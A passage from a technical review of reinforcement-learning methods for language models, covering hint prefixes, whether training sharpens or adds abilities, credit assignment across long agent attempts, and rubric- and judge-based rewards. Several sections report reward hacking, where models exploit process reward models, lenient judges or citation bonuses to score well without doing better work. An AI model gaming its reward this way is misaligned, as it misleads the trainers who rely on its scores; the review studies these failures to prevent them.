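*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses known solutions without training the model to reproduce them. When all attempts at a task fail, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the correct solution and computes next-token probabilities at every point in each failed attempt. The model is then trained to match those probabilities. On science questions in four fields, average accuracy rose to 70.3%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary GRPO. The copy is used only when every attempt at a task fails, so its influence fades as the pass rate rises. This is deliberate, because the copy has its own biases and would eventually limit the model's improvement.

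### Start part-way through a known solution

Go-Explore's method of returning to a promising situation is easy to reproduce with text. The trainer gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and the model writes the rest. The model succeeds more often when the prefix is longer.

In *POPE*, Qu and colleagues applied this to their 256 hard problems, each with a known solution, often written by a person. For each problem, they tried several prefix lengths and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once before this training. They then trained the model on an equal mixture of problems with and without the prefix. The model learned only to continue from the prefix, not to reproduce it.

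Training on the hard problems without prefixes had already raised the pass rate to 13.6%, so most of these problems were very hard for the model but not impossible. Prefixes raised it a little further, to 15.5%. They had a larger effect on the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), which rose from 32.9% to 42.5%. Prefixes also reduced interference from easier problems. With a thousand of these in the training mixture, the pass rate on the hard problems was 14.0% with prefixes and 2.2% without them. These scores are for problems in the training set, but the model also improved on new ones, scoring 37.8% on problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, compared with 31.0% after training on the hard problems alone.

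A fixed prefix gives too much help once the model has improved. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) instead adjusts the prefix length during training. Every ten updates, the training program checks the recent pass rate and lengthens or shortens all the prefixes to bring the rate closer to 50%. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. In the last fifth of training, the program shrinks all the prefixes to nothing. Beliaev trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on about 6,800 hard maths problems and compared the result with most of the alternatives above. All methods were given the same amount of computing, and the scores are for 1,000 new problems with no prefix.

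| Training method | Pass rate on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO with 8 attempts per problem | 30.1% |
| The same, without the problems it can't solve | 30.8% |
| GRPO with 16 attempts per problem | 31.7% |
| Imitation of the solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Prefixes of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Prefixes that shrink on a schedule | 36.8% |
| Prefixes that adapt to the pass rate | 48.2% |

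Each figure has a random error of about three points, so the four rows from plain GRPO to imitation barely differ. The adaptive prefixes lead by much more than that. But an advantage this large needs independent confirmation, because Beliaev designed the winning method, ran the comparison alone and has not released the training code. Several of the other rows also come from a single run, and the budget leaves out the one-time measurement of each problem's difficulty.

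The gain was largest for the smallest model. Adaptive prefixes raised the pass rate from the 19.6% achieved with GRPO to 41.8% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, and from 54.9% to 64.1% for the one with 4 billion. This fits the idea that prefixes mainly help with problems that have no successes, since a weaker model has more of them. The exact target mattered less. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results, while a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%.

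The same idea works in reverse for tasks that the model nearly always gets right, where every advantage is also zero. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) started a model part-way through its own rare failed attempts, so that it had to find and correct the error. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems.

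### When hints don't carry over

A model trained with hints may get better at finishing solutions without getting better at starting them. The training reward rises whether or not the model learns to start solutions, so a trainer has to keep testing it without hints and check for a growing gap between its pass rates with and without them.

Qu and colleagues produced such a gap on purpose. They suspected that hints carry over because reasoning models tend to revisit earlier steps. A model that reworks the given part in its own words passes through stages it could also reach alone, and learns how to succeed from there. To test this, they told the model not to repeat, rephrase or refer to the given part. It then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it, and its unaided solutions stopped resembling the hinted ones. This fits their explanation, although one comparison with one model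 can't rule out other explanations.

A related weakness, which Beliaev points out, is that a model with a 50% pass rate on the last few steps of a solution practices only those steps, so his method removes the prefixes before training ends. In his tests, however, this final stage added only about three points, and a model that kept its prefixes to the end of training still scored 44.8% when tested without them.

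### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Researchers disagree about what it means when a trained model solves a problem it used to fail. Some think reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally, an effect they call sharpening. Others think reinforcement learning can build abilities the base model lacked.

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared pass@k before and after training. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the trained models usually did better with one attempt per problem, but their lead disappeared with many attempts, and sometimes the base models solved more. If training had taught the models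 to solve new kinds of problem, the lead should have lasted.

Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's score with one attempt by 2.1 points, but its score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, so most were not far beyond its ability.

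However, sharpening in the literal sense, which means making the base model's likely outputs even likelier, doesn't explain the whole gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. Sampling from the base model in a way that sharpened its outputs brought no consistent improvement on AIME. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain could therefore be recovered from a small number of decisions where training had replaced the base model's first choice. Some of these changes were trivial. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the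 gain by itself.

However, Cai and colleagues cite work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did expand what a model could solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a run that seemed to have levelled off at 30.0% accuracy but reached 40.8% after another 2,000 updates. These scores are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more tries.

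Cai and colleagues did measure this. Their own method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three rounds, the model first studied up to 20 problems at or beyond its limit, with solutions written by a teacher model, so the new abilities may have come from the teacher. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that imitating a stronger model widens pass@k where reinforcement learning doesn't. A stronger model may also explain Beliaev's result. After training, his model solved about 17% of the problems it had earlier failed 16 times out of 16, but the prefixes came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

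The star puzzle is a cleaner case, because the model went from no successes to reliable ones through rewards alone. Prakash and Buvanesh mention that Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar strategy to get past an initial pass rate of zero in a programming study. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this happens because training makes the model more reliable at small steps, until it can combine them into solutions it never produced before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. Pass@256 therefore rises from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the model has only become more reliable at each step.

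On this account, the two sides are partly describing the same process at different scales. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no solution is impossible for the base model, but finding one may take a hundred attempts or a hundred million. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, concludes that how much the base model constrains the result depends on the model, the task and the length of training.

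A fair test would start with a type of problem that the base model fails thousands of times in a row. The trainers would train the model on these problems without solutions from people or stronger models, then give the base and trained models the same large number of attempts at new problems of that type. If their scores converge as the attempts increase, training has mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If the trained model keeps its lead, it has learned to solve problems that the base model could not solve in practice.

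The graders would also have to read the reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Scores at large k therefore overstate the ability of a model that guesses widely, which may be part of why base models catch up. Cai and colleagues note that some studies find a real improvement in reasoning when they judge the steps as well as the answer.

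For now, ordinary training on a fixed set of maths problems looks mostly like sharpening, but the star puzzle suggests that rewards alone can take a model beyond that if it learns the parts on easier tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether this extends to mathematics or programming in general. They could generate puzzles of any size with a short program, but few kinds of real work have such a ready supply of easier versions.

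## Work out which steps of a long attempt earned the result

When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, every step gets the same credit or blame, so it takes many attempts to identify the useful steps. Suppose that running the tests before editing raises a model's pass rate from 50% to 55%. With only pass-or-fail results, it would take about 1,600 attempts, half with the early test run and half without, for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A long attempt contains dozens of such choices, and GRPO typically compares only eight or sixteen attempts at each task.

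Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a result. Researchers have tried estimating how each step changed the chance of success, grading the steps, looking back from the known result, and using feedback that contains more than a number.

### Track the chance of success

Let V be the probability that the model will go on to succeed from a given point in an attempt. A step's credit is the change in V that it made. For the failed attempt at the empty-list bug that ended in a poor fix, with invented but plausible values of V, the credit looks like this:

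| Step | V before | V after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Finds the faulty line | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| Writes a poor fix | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Submits it | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The credits add up to −0.25, the advantage GRPO gave to every step of this attempt. Here the poor fix gets negative credit, and the two good steps get positive credit even though the attempt failed.

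V, known as the value function, is hard to estimate. PPO estimates it from the unfinished attempt using a second model, called a critic. The critic takes a lot of memory, and according to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), its predictions are badly biased when attempts are long and rewards are rare. The paper quotes mixed results from earlier work on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating some food and putting it away. PPO completed more tasks than GRPO with a 7-billion-weight model (80.4% against 77.6%), but far fewer with a 1.5-billion-weight model (54.4% against 72.8%).

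A trainer can estimate V without the critic by returning to a point in the attempt, letting the model finish from there several times and counting the successes. But eight fresh endings from each of 150 turns would use about as many tokens as 600 more attempts, and eight is still too few. When V is near 50%, the estimate has a random error of about 18 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of most single steps. And if the model can't do the task at all, every ending fails, as Prakash and Buvanesh found with their star puzzle.

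GiGPO, a method from 2025, makes a similar comparison without extra attempts. It finds points where the model was shown exactly the same thing in several attempts at a task, such as the same web page, and compares the results that followed each choice. This only works if the attempts have such points in common. Two attempts may also reach the same page after different steps, which makes the comparison misleading.

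*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes GiGPO's local comparison with GRPO's whole-attempt advantage. At each step, its method, GACA, calculates the ratio of how improbable the model's output was to the average for that attempt. If that ratio is c, the local comparison gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1. The idea is that an improbable output often marks a real choice between actions, where the local comparison is more useful.

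On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole-attempt advantage alone scored 85.9% and the local comparison alone 84.6%. An equal mixture of the two scored 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture 96.9%. Shuffling the adaptive weights among the steps of each attempt lowered the score to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weights. However, the 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and a repeat might differ by a few points.

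### Grade the steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It learns from steps that people have marked right or wrong, or from fresh endings like those above, so most of the work is done once, in advance.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models for DeepSeek-R1 and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts in the model's January 2025 paper. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to decide whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. They also expected a learned grader to lead to reward hacking. Retraining the grader to prevent this would take more computing power and complicate training.

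Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, saw the same hacking. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on the product of its step scores instead of on whether the answer was right. It solved 14.2% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. They print one answer that has neatly numbered steps but a basic reasoning error. A different process reward model, not used in training, gave such answers an average score of 0.03, while the one used in training gave them 0.51.

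VeriGate's remedy is to give the verifier priority over the process reward model. If a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, VeriGate is simply GRPO. It uses the process reward model only when every attempt fails. Each step then receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt, so it gets credit for what it led to. The method subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, so a habit that raises all the scores equally gets no credit.

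Crediting each step with its own score plus all later scores makes training favour early steps over equally good late ones. If ten steps each score 0.9, the first receives 9.0 and the last 0.9.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for their smaller model and 12% for one with 7 billion weights. They averaged the relative gains on each benchmark, and a relative gain looks large when the starting score is small. The average score on the six maths benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Most of the 12% comes from one extra correct answer on a 30-problem AIME paper. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model without using step grades.

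The evidence for the gate is better. Adding it to the training on step-score products, which had gone badly without it, brought the average back up from 10.0% to 26.7%. So a process reward model seems to do little harm as a fallback, but it's less clear how much it helps.

The model can also grade itself. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short assessment of its progress before each action, and training converts each assessment to a score of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Over a 50-step attempt, positive assessments could add up to 5 points, while completing the task earns 1. The researchers therefore ignore these scores for the first 40 updates, phase them in over the next ten, and phase them out between updates 70 and 80.

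With a 7-billion-weight model on ALFWorld, GRPO reached 83.6%. Having the model write the assessments before it acted, without rewarding them, raised this to 92.2%, and adding the rewards raised it to 95.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the assessments themselves. The rewards help distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones, but they don't assign credit to individual steps, because Wang and colleagues add them into one total that applies to every step.

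### Look back from the result

Suppose a model goes left at a certain fork half the time, but went left in 90% of its successful attempts. Going left must then have multiplied its chance of success by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. This follows from Bayes' rule:

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success)

The right-hand side is the credit a trainer wants. The trainer can get it from the left-hand side without any new attempts, by estimating how much more likely an action looks once the attempt is known to have succeeded.

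HCAPO, the method in Tan and colleagues' paper, uses the model being trained to estimate which actions earned the result. After a successful attempt, the training program adds the outcome to the prompt and has the model recompute the probability of each action it took. This takes only 8.3% of training time because the model generates no new text. The program gives more of the reward to actions with a high probability in hindsight, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

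As a shortcut, HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt, instead of by the action's probability without hindsight, as Bayes' rule requires. A routine action that the model would have taken anyway can therefore score well even if it didn't matter. HCAPO also can't separate the good steps in a failed attempt from the mistake, because failures get zero reward and every step in them scores zero. Tan and colleagues expect credit to be less precise with small models, which reason less well about what happened.

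Even so, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description, it reached 73.8%, compared with 66.1%. It also took about 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt instead of 7.8, which suggests that GRPO had been rewarding wasted steps.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the summaries that long-running models already write. In a long search for information, a model eventually reaches the limit of how much text it can read at once, so it writes a summary and continues from that. Cursor's commercial coding model, Composer 2, also does this. In Self-Credit, each summary must also cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, and a cited turn gets extra credit if the attempt succeeds.

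A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the training program checks citations against other attempts at the same question. It matches similar turns across attempts, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed attempt does, the bonus grows. If both kinds of attempt cite it, the bonus disappears. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, the turn gets a larger penalty than the rest of the attempt.

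The test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches of a fixed document collection to answer. One baseline used summaries but gave every turn the same credit.

| | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Summaries, equal credit | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Self-Credit without the check against other attempts | 28.9% | 41.0% |
| Self-Credit with random turns cited | 32.5% | 38.6% |
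| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

For the smaller model, unchecked citations did worse than no citations, and random ones did no better. Its assessments of its own steps became useful only after being corrected against other attempts. When Yin and colleagues removed only the penalties for turns that recurred in failed attempts, this model searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer. The test set has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, but Self-Credit leads equal credit by seven or eight questions at both model sizes.

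### Use feedback that contains more than a number

A failed test usually comes with an error message, and a colleague who rejects a patch usually explains why, but GRPO discards this information and uses only a reward of 0.

One way to train on an error message is to compare the model's probabilities with and without it. Suppose the model's fix for the empty-list bug still reads the first item of the list, and the test fails with "list index out of range". The trainer puts that message before the same attempt and has the model recompute its probabilities at each token. Most hardly change, but at the faulty line, the code the model wrote becomes less likely and a check for an empty list becomes more likely. The trainer then adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the message move closer to those with it. A reviewer's written criticism can replace the error message.

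This is self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. It requires one more reading of each attempt and directs the correction at particular tokens. But the copy has to be able to interpret the feedback. If the message only reports a crash and the model can't identify the cause, the probabilities won't shift in a useful direction, and a mistaken criticism will shift them the wrong way.

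In on-policy distillation, the teacher is a separate and usually stronger model. The student writes the attempt, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose. The correction for each token is commonly log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the correction is about −3.9, while a token to which both give the same probability gets 0. Because the student wrote the text, it learns what to do after its own mistakes, which the teacher's attempts would seldom show. The method requires a better model to exist already, so it can pass on an existing ability but can't easily create one that no model has.

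Giving the teacher the answer instead of making it stronger has a different drawback. A teacher that can see the solution doesn't have to search for it, so it assigns higher probability to text that goes straight to the solution. The student may learn the same confidence without having the information behind it. Fu and colleagues warn that such training can stop a model from exploring. The I-SDPO method from the previous section limits this risk by using its informed copy only when every attempt has failed.

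### Count how much of a known solution an attempt has reached

A worked solution can also show how far an attempt got. In progressive point matching, Fu and colleagues list the intermediate results in one known solution, which the model never sees, and count how many of them an attempt has reached.

Take a theorem whose known proof goes through five lemmas. With the theorem itself, that makes six points. The training program cuts each attempt into four chunks, and another model reads the attempt up to the end of each chunk and counts the points so far. If φₖ is the count after chunk k, starting from φ₀ = 0, the chunk's reward is the increase:

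rₖ = φₖ − φₖ₋₁

Suppose attempt A proves lemmas 1 and 2 in its first chunk, follows a dead end in the second, proves lemma 3 in the third and then reaches its length limit. Attempt B proves lemma 1, makes no progress for a chunk, then finds a different, more direct route to the theorem and writes up the proof in the last chunk.

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
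| A (no proof) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B (proof), counting only the points it visited | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B (proof), if the theorem counts as every point | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The failed attempt scores higher than the proof on the simple count. Training would then push the model to collect lemmas, or to copy the known route even when a shorter one exists. Fu and colleagues prevent this by counting every point as reached once the attempt reaches the goal. More generally, a lemma counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so an attempt loses no credit for skipping it.

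The rewards for the chunks always add up to the final count, and only an attempt that proves the theorem can score 6. So if some policy could prove the theorem every time, the best policies under this reward are the same as under a reward for the final result alone. But the two rewards can rank other policies differently. Under the chunk rewards, a model that always proved five points and never finished would average 5, while one that proved the theorem 60% of the time and otherwise scored 0 would average 3.6.

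Partial credit also changes how the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the number of sub-problems, n. With only a final reward, the ratio shrinks exponentially with n, as described earlier. Fu and colleagues prove that a single partial-credit score for the whole attempt makes the ratio shrink as 1/√n, under some conditions on how the sub-problems are connected. With separate credit for each turn, the ratio stays about constant if every sub-problem depends on the one before, and grows as √n if they are all independent.

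The test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the generated maths problems on which outcome rewards had failed at 16 and 24 steps. A Gemini model did the counting.

| Reward or training signal | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Whether each chunk is logically sound | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Self-distillation from the solution | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
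| Points, one total per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Assigning credit to each chunk didn't help on short problems and helped most on the longest. Grading chunks for soundness did poorly throughout, perhaps because a step can be correct and still not lead to a solution. The method is also sensitive to how it is set up. On 24-step problems, dividing by the standard deviation lowered the result from 19.1% to 7.1%, and removing the extra reward for a correct final answer lowered it to 6.3%.

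Fu and colleagues' harder test used the problems that their 4-billion-weight model had failed all 16 times. They trained the model at the 4,000-token limit where it never succeeded, then tested it with about 16,000 tokens. GRPO left its pass rate at 0.4%, while Qu and colleagues' method of starting from part of a solution raised it to 1.2%, and progressive point matching raised it to 3.5%. With eight attempts per problem, the success rates were 2.3%, 6.3% and 14.8%, respectively. About 95% of the attempts gave the training process something to learn from, compared with 0.2% when only the final answer counted.

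These scores are still low, and the results only partly support the rule about the goal. The success rate with eight attempts was 9.3% without the rule and 14.8% with it, but when training allowed 8,000 tokens, the figures were 11.7% and 12.5%, too close to tell apart. On a less extreme set of problems, where GRPO could already learn, the method scored 45.9% on new problems against GRPO's 44.1%, but did slightly worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

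Progressive point matching needs a reference solution for every training task, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved. In these experiments, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the solutions to the hardest problems, and some of what the smaller model learned may have come from that model. Tasks that people have already completed, such as bugs with an accepted patch, might also supply solutions.

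### How the reported gains compare

ALFWorld and WebShop are the closest thing to a common test. These are success rates for the same 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Where a step's credit comes from | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Every step gets the same | 77.6% or 83.6% | 66.1% or 65.6% |
| PPO | A learned value function | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | Other attempts in the same situation | 90.8% | 72.8% or 75.2% |
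| HCAPO | The model's hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' self-assessment | Every step gets the same, including self-grades | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| GACA | GRPO and GiGPO, mixed | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Most of these methods beat GRPO by more than chance would explain, but their ranking is unreliable. The two GRPO scores for ALFWorld come from different papers and differ by 6 points, as much as many of the gaps between methods. In GACA, the clearest example, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 96.9%, 24 points above the GRPO score quoted from earlier work. GACA's own run with only a whole-attempt advantage, which is essentially GRPO, reached 85.9%, so more than half of the 24-point gap comes from other differences in training. Chance also makes the ranking less certain, since a score of 90% on the 128 tasks in GACA's smaller ALFWorld test has a random error of about 2.7 points.

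Success here may not carry over to less tidy tasks either. GiGPO does well in ALFWorld, where attempts keep returning to the same few rooms. Yin and colleagues found it slightly worse than GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with the 8-billion-weight model. On GAIA, a set of web research questions, it scored 13.3% against GRPO's 34.3%. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result makes sense because two searches of the open web rarely show exactly the same page.

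All of these models are small. Most have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and the largest has 32 billion, about a thirtieth of what Ord assumed for GPT-4. The tasks are also short. ALFWorld stops an attempt after 50 steps and WebShop usually after 15, while Self-Credit's searches averaged just under 40 turns. By contrast, the bug-fixing models in the first section had up to 150 turns, and commercial agents can work for hours.

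It's hard to tell from these results whether better credit assignment would help the most capable models more or less. In Wang and colleagues' tests on WebShop, the gain was 24 points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 6 points for one with 4 billion. Better models could need less help, or the larger model could simply have had less room to improve, since it already scored 72% with GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, which leaves more room, Self-Credit beat equal credit by 8.5 points at 8 billion weights and by 10.1 at 32 billion. Settling the question would require the same comparison on attempts of several hundred steps, where an early decision may not show its effect until hours later and a model reviewing the attempt has far more steps to misjudge.

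## Score work that no program can check

Essays, medical advice and research plans have no answer key, so no program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. People can judge such work, but not fast enough for training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, a model with 7 billion weights made 16 attempts at each of 12,519 medical questions, five times over. A doctor who spent one minute on each of the resulting answers, about a million in total, would need eight years of full-time work. Trainers therefore use a substitute reward, usually a score from a second model acting as a judge.

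### Why judging can be easier than doing

A judge can score answers it couldn't write itself, because it only needs to tell better attempts from worse ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of remembering a name, which is harder than picking it from a list. Some mathematical problems have the same property. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed trip is quick. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports experiments on this problem in which models with a billion weights learned to recognise valid trips without learning to find them.

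*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) similarly argues that creative work is easier to judge than to produce, because a writer has to search for a text that is both good and new, while a reader has only one text to consider. But the reader's opinion is approximate, so using it to choose texts raises their average quality without guaranteeing that any of them is good.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended maths problems and then check their own steps. Human annotators marked both the solutions and the checks. On all but a few problems, a model checked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that called every step correct would get the same score for checking as for writing, so a higher checking score means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

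Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, producing one can be easier than ruling on borderline cases. Most people can write a polite letter of complaint, but they may disagree about whether a curt one is still polite. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that checking is easy only after somebody has specified what counts as correct, and that models leave out acceptable answers when they write the specification themselves. Some judgments also depend on facts that aren't in the text, such as how the experiments in a research plan will turn out.

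### Reward models, judges and rubrics

Trainers have three main ways to produce a score, listed here from cheapest to most expensive per answer. The cheapest, though, needs a lot of human work before trainers can use it.

**A reward model learns from human preferences.** People read pairs of answers and choose the better one. Training then adjusts a model that gives each answer a number r, so that the numbers predict the choices:

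P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Once trained, it can score a new answer in a single reading. But it gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything people compared. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that too much training against a reward model can produce nonsense with a high score. To limit this, developers usually penalise the model being trained for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

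**A general-purpose model can judge each answer.** This avoids collecting human comparisons but takes more computing power per answer, especially if the judge reasons first. Reasoning seems to help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. Models trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion weights also improved according to a much larger judge that wasn't used in training. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster, which could mean better answers or a trick that worked on both judges.

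**A rubric breaks the judgment into parts.** It is a written list of criteria for one task, and the judge usually marks each criterion separately. A rubric can help even if the judge gives only one overall rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training worked better when the judge read a rubric before giving that rating than when it had none. Each task needs its own rubric, and a model usually writes it. Rubrics drafted with a reference answer matched human preferences better than those drafted without one. In *ClinAlign* (2026), doctors corrected the drafts, which improved results further and reduced hacking of vague criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) stresses that a rubric is also easier to interpret than a single number, because a trainer can see which criterion an answer failed.

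### One answer scored by hand

Suppose a user writes, "I started taking lisinopril for my blood pressure two weeks ago, and last night my lips swelled up. What should I do?" Lisinopril can cause this swelling, which is dangerous if it spreads to the airway. A rubric for this question might list three things the answer should contain and, with a negative weight, one thing it shouldn't.

Mahmoud and colleagues use the following formula, in which w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not:

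R = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of all |w|)

A short answer reads, "Lisinopril is the likely cause. Stop taking it and go to an emergency department now." A longer answer adds, "Look out for changes in your breathing, your energy and your general well-being. Your doctor can switch you to ramipril, which doesn't have this side effect."

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, careful judge | Longer answer, careful judge | Longer answer, lenient judge |
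|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names lisinopril as the likely cause | +3 | Yes: 3 | Yes: 3 | Yes: 3 |
| Sends the user to emergency care | +3 | Yes: 3 | Yes: 3 | Yes: 3 |
| Lists three signs of a closing airway | +2 | No: 0 | No: 0 | Yes: 2 |
| Advises waiting to see if it goes down | −2 | No: 2 | No: 2 | No: 2 |
| **Score** | | **8/10 = 0.8** | **8/10 = 0.8** | **10/10 = 1.0** |

The longer answer is worse because ramipril belongs to the same family of drugs as lisinopril and can cause the same swelling. The lenient judge still gives that answer full marks, because it counts "energy" and "general well-being" as signs of a closing airway. If seven attempts in a group of eight resemble the short answer and one resembles the longer one, the lenient judge's average score is 0.825. The longer answer gets an advantage of +0.175 and each of the others gets −0.025, so training makes the bad advice more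 likely.

A careful judge doesn't fully solve this. The rubric has no criterion about other drugs, so the false claim about ramipril doesn't lower the score. If the longer answer had listed three real warning signs and kept that claim, the careful judge would also have given it 1.0.

### How a weak judge changes training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems on a larger scale. They trained the same Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded some of the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward.

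Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
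| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent improvement late in training was therefore false by the panel's standard. Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, then slipped to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

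The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error that were about equally common: the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

The figures for the strong judge should be treated with some caution. GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts about as well as the individual panel members did on about 3,200 expert-marked criteria per subject, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been right. Each set-up also had only one training run.

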